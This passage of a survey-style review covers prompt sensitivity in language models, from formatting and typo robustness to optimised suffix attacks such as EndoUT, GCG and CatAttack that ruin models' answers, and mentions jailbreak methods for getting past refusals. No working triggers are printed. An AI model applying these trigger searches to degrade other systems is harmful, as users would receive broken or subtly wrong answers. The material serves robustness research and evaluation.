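A fall in this number also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is closer to changing its answer. Suppose a suffix lowers the probability of "yes" from 60% to 6% and that of "no" from 20% to 2%, because some unrelated word has become more likely. The log-likelihood of "yes" falls by 2.3, but "yes" is still three times as likely as "no". The calibrated score also can't be used to compare accuracy across different prompts. On film reviews, TinyLlama, one of the three small models in the study, had a score of 5.11 and an accuracy of 45% without demonstrations. With four demonstrations, its score was 0.08 and its accuracy 86%.

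For ordinary rewordings there is often no attacker and no single altered input to compare with. The usual measure is then the best-to-worst spread over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of equivalent prompts:

$$\text{spread} = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} a(p) - \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} a(p)$$

Adding prompts can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over five prompts is not comparable to one over a hundred. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts depends less on the number of prompts.

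Both numbers describe averages, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, on science questions with 12 templates. When another language model marked the answers, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was only half a percentage point. But when people checked 50 of the questions, they found that the model had answered 14% of them correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and that these changes had mostly cancelled out in the average.

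### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a stored list of altered inputs, usually made by attacking some other model. An adaptive test runs a fresh search on the model under test. The difference matters because robustness is normally a claim about the worst case. For a set $\mathcal{T}$ of allowed triggers, the worst case is

$$a_{worst} = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} a_t$$

Every trigger tested gives an upper bound on this value, since the worst trigger must do at least as much damage. A static list gives a fixed bound, however much compute the tester has. A fresh search can keep lowering the bound, and would reach the true minimum if it could try every possible trigger. In practice it tries far fewer, so even an adaptive test only approaches the worst case.

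In *PromptRobust*, an early and widely used benchmark, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) put both kinds of test in one table. They altered the instructions in prompts with typos, synonyms and added sentences, using searches that needed only the model's outputs. A search took about 100 passes over the dataset for each altered prompt, which was too expensive on GPT-4, so they tested GPT-4 only with prompts optimised against ChatGPT. Across 13 datasets, the average relative drop was 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. Flan-UL2, a smaller open model, also had an average drop of 8%, but with prompts optimised against it directly. The two 8% results are therefore not equivalent, and a search on GPT-4 itself might have found a larger drop. GPT-4's accuracy even rose slightly on two of the datasets, as can easily happen with alterations chosen for a different model.

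Static tests are still useful because they take little compute and give every model identical inputs. They also represent a realistic attacker who has access only to a different model and must hope that a trigger transfers to the target. A static result is evidence about that attacker, but it does little to rule out stronger attacks by someone with full access.

### Brittlebench: separating brittleness from difficulty

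A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of how it is worded. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure designed to separate these two causes.

One study takes an existing benchmark and creates variants of each question in ways that should not change the correct answer. Some variants contain typos or stray spaces, while others add a persona, pad the prompt with quotation marks or paraphrase it. To check that the riskiest changes preserved the meaning, GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found five that had lost information needed for the answer. The model under test then answers every variant, and the results form a table where $Y_{ij} = 1$ if it answered question $i$ correctly in variant $j$ and 0 otherwise.

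The variance of all the entries splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

Here $D$ stands for the question and $P$ for the variant. If the model answers question $i$ correctly on a fraction $q_i$ of the variants, the difficulty part is the variance of the $q_i$, and the brittleness part is the average of $q_i(1-q_i)$. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the brittleness part. The brittleness score is the sum of the brittleness parts over all benchmarks, divided by the sum of the total variances.

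If the shares of correct answers on four questions are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average accuracy is 62.5% and the total variance is 0.234. Only the third question is unstable, so the brittleness part is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The score is 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%.

Because the score is a fraction, it also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a better model always gets the fourth question right, so that its shares are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1. Its answers are as unstable as before, but the total variance falls to 0.109 and the brittleness score rises to 57%. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model changes its answers often. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models, a figure best read alongside the unscaled variance.

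The score is also an average over variants, so it is poor at detecting triggers. If a model gets the same half of the questions right in 19 harmless wordings and none right in a twentieth that contains a trigger, its brittleness score is about 10%, even though that one wording reduced accuracy from 50% to zero.

Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from randomness in the model's output. Any such randomness counts as brittleness, so they describe the wording part as an upper bound. Running identical prompts repeatedly would allow a third term for this randomness.

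### IPS: looking inside the output score

Brittlebench measures only whether the final answer is right. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), a score that can register a change even when the answer stays the same.

The starting point is the model's log-odds for the correct answer, $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The method hides different combinations of words in the question and the answer options behind a placeholder token and records $v$ each time. The template around them stays visible. From these values it computes an effect for every set $S$ of words:

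$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

where $x_{S'}$ is the input with only the words in $S'$ visible. For two words, this is what the pair contributes beyond the contributions of each word alone. Suppose a review says "not bad" and the correct answer is "positive".

| Visible words | Log-odds of "positive" | Effect of the set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Starting value |
| "not" | −0.3 | −0.3 |
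| "bad" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| "not bad" | +0.8 | 0.8 + 0.3 + 1.5 = +2.6 |

The three effects add up to 0.8, the model's score for the full phrase. Qin and colleagues also extract a second kind of effect, which applies when at least one word in the set is visible. They choose the division between the two kinds that minimizes the total size of the effects.

They then repeat the procedure with a slightly different template. Their five templates differ only in details such as capital letters and colons. After rescaling the effects so that their sizes lie between 0 and 1, they keep those larger than 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. Writing $\tilde{I}_S$ and $\hat{I}_S$ for the rescaled effects under the two templates, the change in each is

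$$d_S = \frac{|\tilde{I}_S - \hat{I}_S|}{(|\tilde{I}_S| + |\hat{I}_S|)/2}$$

IPS is the average of $d_S$ over the remaining effects, all pairs of templates and all inputs. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when every effect changes sign. In one example from the paper, an effect moves from 0.624 to 0.608 and contributes 0.03, while another moves from 0.518 to −0.059 and contributes 2.

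Among 50 open models, IPS ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, so even the most stable model was closer to the maximum than to zero. An average of 1.27 would result if every effect kept its sign but grew more than fourfold. Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the larger effects were unstable. Models with a higher IPS also tended to give less consistent answers, which suggests that the score measures a real property of the models. Qin and colleagues also use IPS to compare training methods and numbers of demonstrations.

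The score needs careful interpretation. The formula guarantees that the effects add up to the output of any function, so the exact match is not evidence that a model combines words in this way. Better evidence is that the largest 3% to 5% of effects closely reproduced the output. The change measure can also overstate changes in small effects, because it counts a move from 0.11 to −0.01 as much as one from 0.9 to −0.9. The placeholder is an unusual token that differs between models, and it could have effects of its own.

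IPS also requires more access and computation than counting errors. The tester needs token probabilities and must be able to replace words at the embedding level. $n$ words have $2^n$ combinations, so 20 words require about a million masked inputs for each template. Qin and colleagues reduce this number by treating uninformative words as fixed or merging words into phrases.

### What a result needs alongside it

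A success rate of 50% means little unless the reader also knows the rate without a trigger and the rate for random tokens given the same number of tries. If the tester ran five searches and kept the best trigger, the result describes only the best of five, and the report should include the other four. The choice of template can matter just as much. On a fake-review task, one set of five-token triggers from Xu and colleagues had an average success rate of 49.4%, with a standard deviation of 39.6 points across only four templates.

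Decoding settings determine how much of a change in a model's answers is noise. Repeated runs should give the same answer with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, but may give different answers with sampling. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each input correctly, about 10% of the answers that were right on the first run will be wrong on the second, even without a trigger. A study that samples its answers should therefore run the untriggered prompt at least twice and report the rate at which right answers become wrong as a baseline.

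The method used to score answers can affect the results more than the prompt does. With the same Gemma-2 model and templates, Hua and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 28 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but half a point when a second model judged the written answers. Romanou and colleagues instead asked the model to put its answer inside a fixed tag and extracted only that. If a trigger disrupts this format, the response would count as an error even if the model chose the right option, so it helps to report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

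Using a model as the judge avoids many formatting problems, but the judge has the same kind of sensitivity that the test is supposed to measure. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent sets of judging instructions on ten questions. The majority verdict was the same on eight questions for one judge and on seven for another, though ten questions are too few for a precise rate. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can give different verdicts under identical instructions, so some of the disagreement after a rewording is noise.

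Judges' mistakes can also create a difference between two models where none exists. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one model's answers, it reports 60%. If the values are 76% and 16% on the other's, it reports 46%. The same can happen within one model, because a garbled trigger may produce garbled answers that the judge misreads more often than normal ones. A tester who relies on a judge therefore has to check its errors against human verdicts separately for each model, and separately for answers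 with and without the trigger.

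## How much do ordinary small changes to a prompt matter?

The accidental damage from typos, rewordings and stray words is the baseline for judging an optimised trigger. Published estimates of this damage range from almost nothing to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, the change and the scoring method.

### Formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts: the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of answer options. They ran 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks with one or five demonstrations in the prompt. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, differed by 76 points between two equivalent formats.

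Most gaps were far smaller, with a median spread of 7.5 points among ten randomly chosen formats across models and numbers of demonstrations. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction training didn't remove the effect. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats.

A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so comparing models in a single format is risky. When one of two LLaMA-2 models (13 billion and 70 billion parameters) led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time.

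Sclar and colleagues kept the choice and order of the demonstrations fixed, because Lu and colleagues had already found in 2022 that order affects the output. One cause of this effect is recency bias, a tendency to favour the labels that appear last in the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a 2021 correction for this and similar biases. Like the calibrated loss of Soor and colleagues, the correction adjusts for the model's prior preference among the answers. It measures that preference by using an empty phrase such as "N/A" as the input.

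### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Brittlebench covers more kinds of change and more recent models. Romanou and colleagues tested six open-weight models and two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives results for five of the eight models, prompted without demonstrations. The last four columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most damaging change of each kind.

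| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Spelling and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Quotation marks alone halved Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy, while extra spaces and line breaks slightly raised Claude Opus 4.5's. Added context could be a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.

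Changes in spelling and spacing hurt every model, but some of these changes were not very small. By default, the typo program gave each word a 50% chance of an error. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most from runs of up to ten spaces after about one character in ten. Milder changes hurt it less: it lost 1.9 points from joining or splitting words and 0.2 points from spaces around punctuation. The 6.5-point loss is therefore closer to the effect of a badly garbled prompt than to the effect of an occasional slip.

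Paraphrases were nearly harmless for most models. But GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. The exception was GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.7 to 12.4). GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. Both commercial models tested date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

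A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including those where only two neighbours swapped places. One such swap leaves the rank correlation at 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Without demonstrations, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, equivalent to about one or two such swaps. Padding with line breaks reordered the models much more, with an average correlation of 0.63. Demonstrations generally made rankings more stable, but they didn't always protect accuracy. Padding with quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points without demonstrations and 27.3 points with them.

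Changes can also compound. On MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone.

The largest losses were in programming. Spelling and spacing changes cut Llama 3.3-70B's success rate on the HumanEval coding tasks from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models tended to copy the broken spacing into their programs, which then failed to run even when the logic was sound. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same kind of change lowered Llama's accuracy only from 53.8% to 50.5%, and added context raised it to 65.6%. The effect of an ordinary change therefore depends heavily on the task, and it can be positive.

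### One extra word

Most triggers add text without changing the rest of the prompt, so the closest ordinary comparison is an added word that nobody selected for its effect. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested such words on seven models in *Prompt PerturbAItions*. They used 900 questions, 300 each from GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Easy (easy science questions), and added one word to the end of each. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting to varying degrees.

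In the main experiment, each model could answer with only one token. Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, though the drop in the weakest model could easily have been due to chance. Polite words lowered it in five. Random words lowered accuracy more than mild insults did in six models, so much of the effect seems to come from simply having an out-of-place word in the prompt. Stronger insults lowered accuracy more than milder ones in four models, including GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5.

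Shimgekar and colleagues then repeated the test without the one-token limit. The table compares accuracy with and without a random word in both tests.

| Model | One-token answer, no added word | One-token answer, random word | Free answer, no added word | Free answer, random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
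| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 30.4% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 28.7% | 25.1% | 39.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0% | 19.5% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4% | 15.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11.1% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 17.8% |

Most of the effect disappeared when the models could answer freely. Testing five kinds of word on seven models gave 35 comparisons with the unaltered questions. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 24 of them with one-token answers, but in only four with free answers, and chance alone would produce about two. Qwen2.5-7B was the main exception, losing 3.9 points to random words even with free answers.

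The position of the word also mattered. In the one-token test, insults at the end of the question lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 2.8% to 4.2% of its original value, while insults at the start or in the middle changed it by 1.2% at most. This may be because the end of the question comes right before the answer. For several of the small models, however, a word in the middle did more harm.

### The same text in different tokens

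The smallest possible change to a prompt keeps the text the same and alters only how it is split into tokens. For example, a model's vocabulary may contain "revolution" as a single token, but also the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". The tokenizer always chooses the same standard split, so models rarely see any other. Chat users can't choose a different split, though typos and odd spacing also produce unusual tokens.

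Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, replaced the standard division of text into tokens with a random one. They gave a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters ten demonstrations and tested it on seven benchmarks. Accuracy fell on all seven, by amounts ranging from 1.9 points on questions about everyday physics to 13.6 points on a task about the letters inside words. Letter questions are an unusually hard test of this change, because different tokens give the model different information about spelling. On ARC-Easy, accuracy fell by 6.8 points.

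When the questions were divided into tokens at random, dividing the demonstrations at random too gave the model some practice with unusual tokens. This raised accuracy from 70.3% to 81.7% on the letter task and by about 1 to 5 points on the others.

Training on randomly divided text helped more. A smaller Llama model, fine-tuned on the letter task with standard tokens, scored 94.0% on normally divided questions and 29.8 points lower on randomly divided ones. When Steger and colleagues fine-tuned it on randomly divided text, the gap shrank to about half a point in several versions of the method, without meaningfully hurting performance on normal text.

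The same experiment shows that the worst change can do far more damage than a random one. The ordinarily fine-tuned model had 64.2% accuracy on random divisions, but only 6.1% when Steger and colleagues searched for a damaging division of each question. With training on random divisions, the model scored 69.6% under the same kind of search. That is a large improvement, but the loss of about half a point on random divisions greatly understates the worst-case loss.

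### Training models to ignore wording

The equivalent remedy for wording is to train a model on several phrasings of each example. In a master's thesis, Sadrieh found that these phrasings can interfere with each other during training. Each phrasing produces its own gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. In a small Llama model, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

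Sadrieh therefore changed how training combines the gradients. Suppose the gradients from three phrasings would change the same weight by +3, +1 and −2. The plain average is +0.67. One new method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest values across the model, finds the prevailing sign for each weight and averages only the values with that sign. If the first step keeps all three values, the result is +2. A second method, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

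The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 unseen ones, each with several human-written templates. On two small models with all weights trained, both methods roughly halved the variance of an example's score across templates, compared with other ways of training. They lost this advantage on two models with 8 billion parameters. Those were trained with LoRA, which adjusts only small matrices added to the model to save computing resources. Sadrieh suspects that merging gradients weight by weight doesn't work well with LoRA. The larger models' scores already varied less across templates than the small models' scores, whatever the training method.

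Even on the small models, the improvement didn't make all templates equally good. On average, about 54% of the variation within examples came from particular pairings of a template and an example, rather than from some templates being better overall. The new methods mainly reduced that part and did little for templates that worked badly on a whole dataset. Across the training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates still ranged from 34% of the average score on one of the larger models to 57% on one of the small ones.

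A model that answers more consistently isn't necessarily more accurate. Sadrieh picked six examples on which an ordinarily trained model was especially erratic. The model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but for one of those four, that answer was wrong.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. If a template leads a model to write out its answer when the scoring rule accepts only a letter, a correct answer is marked wrong. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options can also mark a correct answer wrong, because the model might have phrased it differently. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, and the clearest case was Gemma-2, whose variation almost vanished when a second model judged the written answers.

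Model rankings also became steadier. For four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with a judge. On a mathematics benchmark, a rule that recognised equivalent expressions gave a correlation of 0.96, as high as the judge's. So a fixed rule can work well if it allows for different ways of writing the same answer.

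The judge did not make every ranking stable, however. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for all seven models, but these include three commercial models, and any clear lead they have over the others would raise the correlation.

Some real sensitivity also remains after the human check. Across all six benchmarks, models answered 27% of the questions correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. The share was 48% for Gemma-2 on GPQA-Diamond and 32% for GPT-4.1-mini on the mathematics benchmark. This test is strict because one deviation in 12 is enough, so an independent 2.6% chance of deviation under each template would produce the 27% share. The inconsistency still matters to someone who asks a question once and can't average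 over templates.

The objection applies most directly to the formatting results from 2023. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the valid answers. Their other method, which matched the start of the written answer, gave even larger spreads. Hua and colleagues criticise both methods, so the 76-point spread probably overstates how much the model's underlying answers changed. Steger and colleagues also relied on probabilities, but they changed only the tokens of the question and kept the wording of the answer options the same, so a format mismatch is a less likely explanation for the losses they found.

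In the one-word study, the effect shrank when models could answer freely, as we would expect if the objection is right. But the one-token limit changes the task as well as the scoring, because the model cannot work through a problem before answering. Some of the errors may therefore have been real failures at a harder task.

The problem affects Brittlebench less, because the models could reason freely before giving their tagged answer, though unreadable answers could still count as errors. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out questions from which they couldn't extract an answer. Typos, missing function words and extra spaces then lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 points for the same changes in the main results. Unreadable answers may explain only part of this gap, because the analysis also appears to weight the benchmarks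 differently. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss to 2.4 points.

Sadrieh argues the opposite, that comparing probabilities can hide sensitivity. The correct option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others, even if the model would write something quite different under each template. In the thesis, the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with probability scoring than with generated answers. But the generated answers were scored with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and can penalise a correct synonym, the same weakness that Hua and colleagues describe. In the outputs that Sadrieh inspected by hand, the models kept to the expected format, which suggests that at least some of the variation was real.

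The two findings may be compatible. Chat models often begin an answer with a phrase of their own, so the probability they assign to an option alone is a poor predictor of what they would write. The models in the thesis had just been trained on tasks that call for a direct answer, so their option probabilities probably predicted their answers better.

A trigger attack and its random-token control therefore have to use the same scoring method. If a one-word trigger lowered GPT-5-nano's score by four points, that would be no more than the drop from a random word with one-token answers, but more than twice the drop from a random word with free answers.

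## How far can a few optimised tokens move a prompted model?

Adding a random word after each question lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on free-form answers by 3.9 points. In a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, a suffix of up to 32 tokens, found by search, lowered the same model's scores by an average of 66.5 points across nine benchmarks. Their method, EndoUT, adds triggers to harmless requests and keeps the models' weights frozen.

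### A search that never sees the tasks

Unlike searches that try to make a model mislabel known examples, EndoUT needs only instructions, without answers. It relies on the token with which the model would most probably begin its reply. For an instruction $u$, call that token $\hat{y}$. The score of a trigger $z$ is the rise in the negative log-probability of $\hat{y}$ when $z$ follows the instruction:

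$$\text{EPD}(z; u) = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid u \oplus z) + \log p(\hat{y} \mid u)$$

EPD stands for Endogenous Preference Disruption, and $u \oplus z$ is the instruction with the trigger appended. If a model would begin with "The" 80% of the time and the trigger lowers this to 8%, the score is log 10, or 2.3.

A high score doesn't imply a wrong answer. For example, a suffix containing an instruction to reply in French would score well but might leave every answer correct. Wu and colleagues tested separately from the search whether disrupting the first token also harms the rest of the reply.

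In the search, a small language model (Qwen3-1.7B) reads each of 14,824 instructions from a public dataset and proposes a short phrase to add to it. Each phrase is scored using probabilities from the model under attack, and reinforcement learning trains the small model to propose more high-scoring phrases. At the end, the small model writes one phrase per instruction, and the highest-scoring phrase becomes the trigger. Because each phrase is scored on a single instruction, the selection does not favour phrases that work on many inputs.

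Wu and colleagues ran this search separately for each of their four instruction-trained models. They then added each model's trigger, unchanged, to every question in nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. The search used no benchmark questions, correct answers or benchmark scores, so any drop in benchmark performance is evidence that the trigger transfers to new inputs and tasks.

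### The size and form of the loss

Scores fell by an average of 40.2 points, about 65% of the models' original scores. They fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest average drops were on ARC's science questions (62.4 points) and GSM8K's school mathematics problems (58.4). Scores on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell by only 25.0 points, but the original scores were lower there, and the relative drop was 66%.

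| Model | EPD of the chosen trigger | Mean loss in points | Mean loss with triggers from five other proposal models | Most common failure in a reviewed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 66.5 | 8.5 to 30.2 | Reply collapses to something very short (88.0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.8 | 45.9 | 1.1 to 47.7 | Unreadable format (62.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2 | 27.9 | 10.1 to 33.3 | Long, off-task text (96.8%) |
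| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 20.5 | 2.7 to 34.2 | Wrong but well-formed answer (61.2%) |

The EPD values are very large. With natural logarithms, even Llama's 33.4 means that the trigger made the preferred first token about 3 × 10¹⁴ times less probable on the instruction that produced that score. The four models rank in the same order by EPD as by loss, which suggests that EPD carries some information about harm, though four models are too few to establish a relationship.

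The failures in the last column come from 1,000 answers whose scores had fallen, 250 per model. Three annotators sorted them without knowing the model or trigger. Most failures looked like ordinary mistakes only in Llama, the least damaged of the four models. In the other three, the reply usually broke down in a way that a user would notice. The ARC results also suggest that replies broke down. The reported losses imply an average score of about 84% without the trigger and 22% with it, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Replies with no readable choice could easily explain an average below chance, which bad choices alone would be unlikely to produce.

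This distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to plant believable errors, but hardly at all to someone who wants to make an assistant useless. If the sampled proportions held for all the failures, wrong but well-formed answers would account for roughly 12 or 13 of Llama's 20.5 lost points and at most 8 of Qwen's 66.5.

The form of failure seems to depend heavily on the trigger, and the annotators reviewed only one trigger per model, so the table doesn't show how each of the four models fails in general. Wu and colleagues grouped failed outputs by similarity for 24 model-trigger pairs, with six triggers per model. In 19 pairs, at least 70% of the failures fell into one group. When they pooled all six triggers for a model, the largest group held only 20% to 49% of the failures.

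### How much depends on the search

The six triggers for each model came from repeating the search with different proposal models. All 24 triggers lowered the average score, by between 1.1 and 66.5 points. The default proposal model happened to produce the largest average loss, 40.2 points, while the mean over all six was 22.8. An attacker who cannot test proposal models in advance might expect a loss closer to 22.8 points.

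Even the ranking of the models depends on which model proposes the triggers. With the default proposal model, Qwen2.5-7B lost three times as many points as Llama-3.1-8B. With triggers proposed by Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 34.2. So the range from 20.5 to 66.5 points reflects what one search found on each model, and is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

Wu and colleagues also tested the 20 highest-scoring candidates for each model from the default search. All 80 lowered the average score, and on Gemma the top five lowered it more on average than the one with the highest EPD. The main result therefore doesn't depend on four lucky strings. But the 80 candidates are probably not very independent, because reinforcement learning had narrowed the proposals so far that, across 1,000 instructions, the small model's output was about as varied as a choice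 among 7 to 63 equally likely strings.

Position and length made a large difference too:

| Setting | Mean change in score |
|---|---|
| Suffix, up to 32 tokens | −40.2 |
| Random position, up to 32 tokens | −27.3 |
| Prefix, up to 32 tokens | −25.1 |
| Suffix, up to 16 tokens | −20.9 |
| Suffix, up to 64 tokens (Qwen2.5-7B only) | −26.1, compared with −66.5 for 32 tokens |
| Prefix generated from a placeholder instead of a real instruction | −16.3 |
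| New prefix generated for each question | −14.3 |

The suffix's advantage is not surprising, because a suffix is closest to the start of the reply, where the score measures disruption. However, each position had its own search, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of moving a given trigger from the end of a question to the beginning.

The loss was smaller with a limit of 64 tokens than with 32, even though the higher limit allows every trigger that the lower one does, so its most damaging trigger must be at least as bad. The search must therefore have missed better triggers or found ones with a higher EPD that did less harm. In either case, the smaller loss reflects the search, not the model's tolerance of long triggers. The last two rows suggest that much of the effect comes from choosing among thousands of scored candidates, since a trigger written specially for each question did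 less damage than one well-chosen trigger for all of them.

In each of these comparisons, the default setting did the most damage on average. Wu and colleagues fixed each trigger before looking at its benchmark scores, so they didn't choose triggers by their results. Benchmark results could still have influenced the default settings, in which case 40.2 points would be an optimistic estimate of what a search without task feedback achieves.

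### What the comparisons can and cannot establish

Wu and colleagues tested eight alternatives on the same models and benchmarks, leaving each method's own objective in place.

| Added text | What the method was built for | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Universal trigger in the style of Wallace and colleagues (prefix) | Errors on a chosen task | +0.4 |
| BEAST (suffix) | Getting past refusals | +0.3 |
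| AmpleGCG (suffix) | Getting past refusals | −1.8 |
| AdvPrompter (suffix written for each input) | Getting past refusals | −3.4 |
| Typos, synonyms, punctuation and similar changes | Testing robustness | −6.5 |
| Hand-written instructions about length, format, caution or distracting matters | Serving as a control | −12.1 |
| System Prompt Poisoning | Making a model less useful through its system prompt | −19.1 |
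| GCG (suffix) | Getting past refusals | −24.3 |
| EndoUT (suffix) | Disrupting the start of the reply | −40.2 |

The most informative comparison is with the ordinary changes. For each model and benchmark, Wu and colleagues used the benchmark scores to pick the most damaging variant from the pool. EndoUT did six times as much damage without using those scores. Even its 22.8-point average over all proposal models is more than three times the damage from the ordinary changes, so the gap does not depend on the favourable defaults.

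The comparison with other optimised triggers is harder to interpret. Four of them came from methods for making chat models comply with requests they should refuse, and there is no reason why such a suffix should spoil a mathematics answer. GCG's suffixes still caused a 24.3-point drop, even though they weren't optimised for this. The experiment doesn't show how GCG, a gradient-guided search, would perform with EPD, or errors on ordinary tasks, as its objective. The results therefore support EndoUT as a complete procedure for this purpose, but they don't show that proposing phrases with a small model is a better way to search than following gradients.

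The table has no random-token control, so it can't show how much of the 40.2 points random text would account for. BEAST and AmpleGCG provide a rough substitute, because they also add optimised suffixes and barely changed the scores. This suggests that an unusual suffix alone is not enough to change the scores much.

It is also unclear whether some triggers work as commands. The small model was instructed to write a short phrase, so its triggers may be readable. If a suffix contains an instruction to reply with one word and the model does so, it has followed an unwelcome instruction, which is a different weakness from being thrown off by meaningless tokens. The results for hand-written instructions indicate how much obedience alone could explain on some tasks. Those instructions lowered scores by 34.3 points on GSM8K but only 1.1 on ARC, where EndoUT lowered them by 62.4. Wu and colleagues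 plan to share the triggers only with vetted researchers, so most readers won't be able to check which kind they are.

All four target models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The study shows that a fixed suffix can ruin such models' answers on unrelated tasks, but it doesn't show whether the same search would work on the much larger models of late 2026.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

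*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ignore readable sentences that have no bearing on the problem. In its method, CatAttack, GPT-4o proposed additions to a mathematics problem, and DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without extended reasoning, tried to solve the altered version. A third model judged whether the answer was wrong, and GPT-4o had up to 20 attempts per problem.

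For 574 of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved, at least one addition led it to a wrong answer. Rajeev and colleagues gave these 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which answered 114 wrongly, a transfer rate of 20%. They then checked by hand and found that 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and confirmed that R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, or just under 10% of the 574.

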